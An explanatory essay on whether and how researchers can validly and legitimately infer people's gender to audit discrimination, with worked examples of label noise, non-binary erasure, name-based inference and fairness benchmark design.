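The people in the chat experiment gave a gender to a program that has none. A recruiter who reads a name on a CV similarly assigns the applicant a gender, and if she rejects the applicant because she thinks the person is a woman, it hardly matters whether she guessed right. Dong and Wang use cases like this to argue that predicting people's gender is always objectionable to some degree, but that researchers can still use the predictions to measure some kinds of discrimination correctly.

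### Legitimacy and validity

People who call gender prediction "wrong" may mean that it gives false answers or that nobody should be doing it. The first objection concerns validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. The second concerns legitimacy, whether a classification deserves authority over the person classified. If a police state accurately identified members of a minority in order to persecute them, its classification would be valid but illegitimate.

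Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes getting others to recognise it. They think every prediction does this to some degree. A prediction ignores what the person would say, even if it happens to match. It also relies on norms, such as which names belong to women, and most lists of labels leave some people out. Citing Butler, they add that software makes norms harder to change, and Lu and colleagues make a similar argument about categories. For example, some trans people have used gender prediction programs to check whether they pass, and they can get a different answer only by changing how they look.

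A use that is "illegitimate" in this sense can still be permissible. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it, which is infringing it without justification. Dong and Wang apply this distinction to auditors, who may be justified in predicting gender if this exposes discrimination that nobody could reasonably detect in another way. They call such uses gender imputation, meaning that the auditor fills in missing labels to describe a whole group or system and makes no decision about any individual.

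Byrne and Stock define women by biology and would not accept that people determine their own gender, so they would need another reason to call an accurate prediction illegitimate. But the claim about validity doesn't depend on this dispute, because Stock and a trans activist could agree on whether an audit had correctly measured how recruiters treat people they perceive as women.

### Measuring something nobody can observe directly

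The idea of validity comes from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between such a concept and the data that stand in for it. One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted patients' future costs instead. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Even accurate cost figures would therefore be a poor measure of need. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

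Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. In a hiring audit, they might look like this:

| Level | Hiring audit |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by gender discrimination in hiring |
| Systematised concept | The difference in interview rates between applicants whom recruiters take for men and for women when reading their CVs |
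| Measurement instruments | Recruiters' ratings of first names, and a formula for the gap |
| Measurements | 30% and 20% |

Wallach and colleagues want to separate debates about the concept, such as the objection that the second row leaves out non-binary applicants, from debates about the instrument, such as the objection that the recruiters rated the names carelessly. They want this partly so that people who can't read code can take part in debates about the concept.

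Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence about validity. One is convergent validity, which for a gender label means that it agrees with a measure researchers already trust, such as self-description. Another is discriminant validity, which means that the label doesn't also measure something unintended. For example, a list of women's names popular in 1950 and men's names popular in 1995 would separate old from young as well as women from men.

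Jacobs and Wallach also count the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity, which makes legitimacy and validity harder to separate. If harm to trans people counts against a measurement's validity, an illegitimate label that harms them is also less valid. Dong and Wang acknowledge this connection, and their claim is easiest to defend if "valid" means descriptively accurate. Jacobs and Wallach are more cautious about inferring gender. They consider self-reports ideal and call inference "fraught" even when researchers have checked it carefully.

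### Matching the label to the discrimination

An accurate label can still describe the wrong thing. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) make this argument about race in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of the dimensions of race. How people identify may be the right variable for studying how they vote, but a police officer who stops drivers goes by appearance, and a landlord on the phone may go by an accent or a surname. These can suggest different races for the same person, so a researcher who picks the wrong one may misstate a disparity or miss part of it.

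The best-known dispute in the field concerns ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. The analysis used race labels from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of its authors told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had assigned them.

Dong and Wang apply the same reasoning to gender. An interviewer sees and hears the applicant, so the relevant label is the gender the interviewer perceives. Someone who screens CVs may see only a name, so a woman called Alex might be perceived as a different gender at each stage of the same application. Men who harass women in the street also act on perceived gender, and may harass a non-binary person whom they take for a woman.

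Which label is suitable also depends on the kind of sexism being measured. In *Whipping Girl* (2007), the trans writer Julia Serano describes two kinds. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity, as when an employer pays women less. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, such as a man fired for wearing a dress, and includes homophobia and transphobia. Serano calls the combination that trans women face trans-misogyny, since people may despise them both for being feminine and for breaking gender norms.

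Imputed gender labels are better for measuring traditional sexism than oppositional sexism. A program that sorts everyone into men and women can help estimate whether an employer prefers men, but it can't identify people who fit neither label. It also misgenders some people, which is itself a form of oppositional sexism.

Experiments can measure some oppositional sexism without predicting anyone's gender. In 2024 the economist Taryn Eames reported sending employers pairs of invented CVs, with pronouns under the name on only one CV in each pair. Adding "they/them" lowered the rate of positive replies by 5.4 percentage points. The results for "he/him" and "she/her" were inconclusive.

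### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose a company selects 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, a gap of 10 points. An auditor has to rely on imperfect labels. Of the people labelled men, 95% are men, and of the people labelled women, 90% are women. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to selection, so that a woman labelled as a man has the same 20% chance as any other woman. The auditor will find

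people labelled men: 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 20% = 29.5%

people labelled women: 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 30% = 21.0%

The measured gap is 8.5 points. In general, if m and w are the true rates, α is the share of wrong labels among people labelled men and β the share among people labelled women, then

measured gap = [(1 − α)m + αw] − [βm + (1 − β)w] = (1 − α − β)(m − w)

With the figures above, this is 10 × (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 8.5. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for demographic parity and a version for true positive rates, where α and β refer only to people with a positive outcome.

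Errors of this kind make discrimination look smaller, but they don't make it appear where there is none. The measured gap keeps its direction if α + β is less than 1 and disappears if α + β equals 1. An auditor who knows the error rates can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − α − β, which here gives 8.5 / 0.85 = 10.

Even a small reduction in the measured gap can matter in law. If the true selection rates are 40% and 31%, the impact ratio is 0.775, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The same label errors would change the measured rates to 39.55% and 31.9%, raising the ratio to 0.807, so the company would appear to pass.

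### When errors depend on the outcome

The assumption that errors are unrelated to selection often fails. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines lending in the United States, where car lenders generally don't know their customers' race. A federal regulator had estimated race from surnames and addresses, and used the estimates to support a $98 million fine against one lender. Critics found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities.

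An invented example from Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen. A lender approves everybody in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one:

| | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 | 30 | 100% |
| Poor neighbourhood | 30 | 70 | 0% |

Suppose everyone who applies from a rich neighbourhood is approved and everyone who applies from a poor one is rejected. If 70% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's come from the rich neighbourhood, the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B will find rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The auditor overstates the gap because the labels are based on neighbourhood, which also determines approval.

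Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the probabilities instead of assigning fixed labels. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood would count as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, with the weights reversed in the poor one. This gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%, because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. In their second example, the lender favours group B at each income level. The true gap is 10 points, but fixed labels give 46 and the probabilities would give about 18. Dong and Wang recommend the same approach for gender, but it reduces the error without removing it.

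### When self-description is the noisier label

In the hiring example, the company treated men and women differently and the auditor's labels were wrong. The roles can be reversed. Suppose that recruiters see only names, and that they select 30% of the people they take for men and 20% of those they take for women. The auditor has accurate self-descriptions:

| Self-description | Recruiters assume a man | Recruiters assume a woman | Selection rate |
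|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 95 | 5 | 29.5% |
| 100 women | 10 | 90 | 21.0% |

The gap is again 8.5 points, although every applicant's gender is recorded correctly. Self-description is now the noisy label for measuring how recruiters respond to perceived gender. The auditor could instead ask other recruiters what gender they would assume from each name. If 98% of these labels in each group matched what the hiring recruiters had assumed, the measured gap would be 9.6 points.

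The difference can be much larger. Recruiters in London may be unable to tell whether many romanised Chinese names belong to men or women. If most applicants had such names, the gap between self-described men and women could be close to zero however prejudiced the recruiters were.

But 8.5 points also correctly measures how much less likely women are than men to get an interview. A government that wants to know how women are doing in the job market needs that number. Dong and Wang consider self-reported identity valid for measuring wage differences but invalid for measuring discrimination by online recruiters. "Invalid" seems too strong for a label that recovers 85% of the gap, though their general point holds.

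### A group that disappears

Neither calculation has a place for anyone who is not a man or a woman. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company that selects 30% of men, 20% of women and 5% of non-binary people. Software with two labels puts half of the non-binary applicants in each group:

| | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 580 | 174 | 30% |
| Women | 380 | 76 | 20% |
| Non-binary people | 40 | 2 | 5% |
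| Labelled men | 600 | 175 | 29.2% |
| Labelled women | 400 | 77 | 19.3% |

The measured gap is 9.9 points, almost exactly the true gap between men and women. The audit would measure traditional sexism well, but it would not show that the company selects non-binary applicants at a quarter of the rate for women. Names, like faces, don't reveal who is non-binary, so the auditor would have to ask. Even then, 40 people would give only a rough estimate.

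### Generated images, films and names

Dong and Wang test their argument on three uses of gender imputation. The easiest to defend is auditing image generators, because the people pictured don't exist, so a label can't misgender them and the only gender to measure is the one viewers perceive.

They still consider this somewhat illegitimate because it reinforces norms about what men and women look like. This claim is much weaker than the one about real people. It depends on whether a count in a research paper affects people's expectations, and they give no evidence that it does. The pictures themselves seem more likely to affect expectations, since far more people see them.

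Film is a harder case. Researchers have used face classifiers on individual frames to compare how long men and women appear on screen. The software may misgender the actors, who are real people, and the frames omit what an audience hears, including the actors' voices and how other characters address them. In one study, the label "androgynous" could mean either that several genders were on screen or that the classification was uncertain. Dong and Wang suggest recognising the actors and looking up their biographies or character descriptions. Biographies alone wouldn't be enough because an actor's gender can differ from the character's. Linda Hunt, for example, won an Oscar for playing a man. Cast lists and scripts would often give the character's gender without face recognition.

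Researchers most often infer gender from names, partly because names are easy to get. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) explain why names are unreliable. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Naming customs change over time, and people change their names. In one evaluation they cite, tools that infer gender or race from names have overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%. For non-binary people, the error rate for gender is almost always 100%.

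Gautam and colleagues accept research on which names a language model associates with "he", and on how people perceive names. They consider it marginally acceptable to study bias with invented people whose names stand for a gender. They reject inferring the identities of real people from their names, even to measure fairness. Their position resembles co-author Os Keyes's objection to classifying faces. Dong and Wang agree about the harm but would allow imputation if the benefits were large enough and no reasonable alternative existed.

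Name-based estimates of gender can be accurate for a whole group. The organisers of a French bioinformatics conference had inferred the gender of past participants from their first names. *Gender-based disparities and biases in science* compares this method with self-identification at the 2021 conference. The gender proportion was 0.503 by name and 0.508 by self-identification, although 12.5% of the names couldn't be classified. This is encouraging for French names, but the proportion would also be right if ten men labelled as women cancelled out ten women labelled as men. Those 20 errors would still shrink any measured gap in how the conference treated men and women.

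*Performance of name-to-gender inference*, which compares three commercial tools on names from around the world, recommends caution when discarding uncertain names. Doing so reduced misclassification but left many more people with no label, especially people from Asian countries. A study of "women in medicine" that discarded uncertain names might therefore omit most Asian women.

Sometimes researchers have no practical alternative to inferring gender. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers it from the names on academic publications because surveying everyone in so large a dataset isn't feasible, though the paper acknowledges that self-identification is the most valid measure of identity. This constraint justifies publishing totals for a research field, but not a list of which researchers are women.

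### Removing gender from a model

Removing gender from a model to avoid the problems with gender labels can create new bias, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* Deleting the gender column isn't enough, so the method they study changes the model's internal representation, the set of numbers it calculates from each person's data, until nobody can recover the person's group from it.

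A disease that affects 30% of men and 10% of women shows why. A model whose representation contains no information about group membership has to flag the same share of men and women, say 20%. Even if it ranks patients perfectly, it will miss 10 of the 30 ill men in every 100 men and flag 10 healthy women in every 100 women. The model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it finds every ill woman and only two thirds of the ill men. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is, which here is 20 percentage points.

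Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Removing group information raised the equalised odds gap in four of the five tabular datasets. On a Dutch dataset, it raised that gap from 0.05 to 0.31, although it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01. The model also became worse at ranking people, as its chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 90% to 71%.

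The X-ray results were more mixed. For fluid in the lungs, the equalised odds gap between men and women fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and the model ranked patients almost as well as before. But the distance between the average risk estimate and the actual rate, which had differed by 0.01 between the sexes, now differed by 0.10. A doctor who relied on the estimates would overestimate the risk for one sex relative to the other.

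These figures come from tests in which the researchers had removed half of the positive cases from one group. This made the groups differ more than they otherwise would, so the effect may be smaller in practice. A milder method, which aligns the groups only among people with the same outcome, did better on the Dutch data, with an equalised odds gap of 0.03 and almost no loss of accuracy.

These methods also require each person's group label during training, to make the groups look alike. A company that wants its model to contain no information about gender therefore has to collect gender labels first.

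### Stable categories, misgendering and surveillance

Most discrimination law names the characteristics it protects, and a claimant has to connect their treatment to one of them. Regulators also compare figures over time, and if an employer redefined its gender categories every year, nobody could tell whether a smaller gap came from fairer hiring or a new definition. Arguments that a category is too unstable to measure can also help companies that discriminate. Dong and Wang point out that businesses and political opponents attacked the lending regulator's race estimates as statistically invalid while trying to limit the regulator's powers.

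Medical researchers have their own reasons to keep bodily categories. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women because they clear it from the body more slowly. Researchers could not have noticed this difference without recording sex. But recorded sex may not be enough when a doctor treats a trans woman who takes oestrogen, because the doctor would need to know whether the difference comes from hormones, body size or something else.

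Neither argument depends on using a single gender column for every purpose. A hospital can record a trans woman's organs and hormones for treatment, and separately record her title for letters. However, together these details would show anyone with access to her file that she is trans, which could endanger her if the government or an abusive relative obtained the file.

Harm from wrong labels depends heavily on who sees them. Gautam and colleagues describe a list of language researchers' names with inferred binary genders, which two researchers published in 2012 and others have continued to use. It misgenders some scientists and includes names they have given up. An auditor who calculates two selection rates and then deletes the individual labels does much less damage. The labels would still be illegitimate by Dong and Wang's definition, but they probably wouldn't restrict an applicant who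 never encounters them.

Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* raises a different worry, that collecting demographic data can distract from the question of whether a system should exist. Its example is software that helps judges decide whom to jail before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the predictions are biased, and much less about whether courts should detain people based on statistical correlations, a question that equal error rates wouldn't answer.

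### What each position would change in a benchmark

A benchmark can test a language model on pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and report the gap in selection rates.

Someone who wants a benchmark with fixed categories of sex would have to add the applicant's sex to each CV, because a name only suggests it. They would also state their definition of sex and keep it the same across versions. They would report results for names alone separately, as results about perceived gender. A medical version would include questions where sex should change the answer and others where it shouldn't.

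Dong and Wang's argument would change the label from "gender" to "gender perceived from a first name". Recruiters from the country in question would rate the names, and the benchmark would record the proportion who took each name for a man's or a woman's. If 60% took Alex for a man, Alex's result would count 0.6 towards men and 0.4 towards women. Oppositional sexism would need a separate test, perhaps using CVs that differ only in whether they mention "they/them" pronouns or a former first name.

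Gautam and colleagues might tolerate the invented applicants, but would prefer the narrower conclusion that the model selects Marius more often than Madeleine. Nobody could then use the list of names to audit how a company treats its real applicants, so the company would have to ask applicants their gender and let them decline to answer.

If identity is something people do, as Lu and colleagues hold, each applicant would need several descriptions, such as one from the CV, one from a professional profile and one from a former colleague. The benchmark would report the gap under each description. This would make it longer and harder to summarise in a single score, but Lu and colleagues would probably accept that.

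To address the worry raised by Partnership on AI, an employer would also have to give the same CVs to human recruiters and compare their decisions with the model's. A gap between groups can't show whether using the model is better than not using it.
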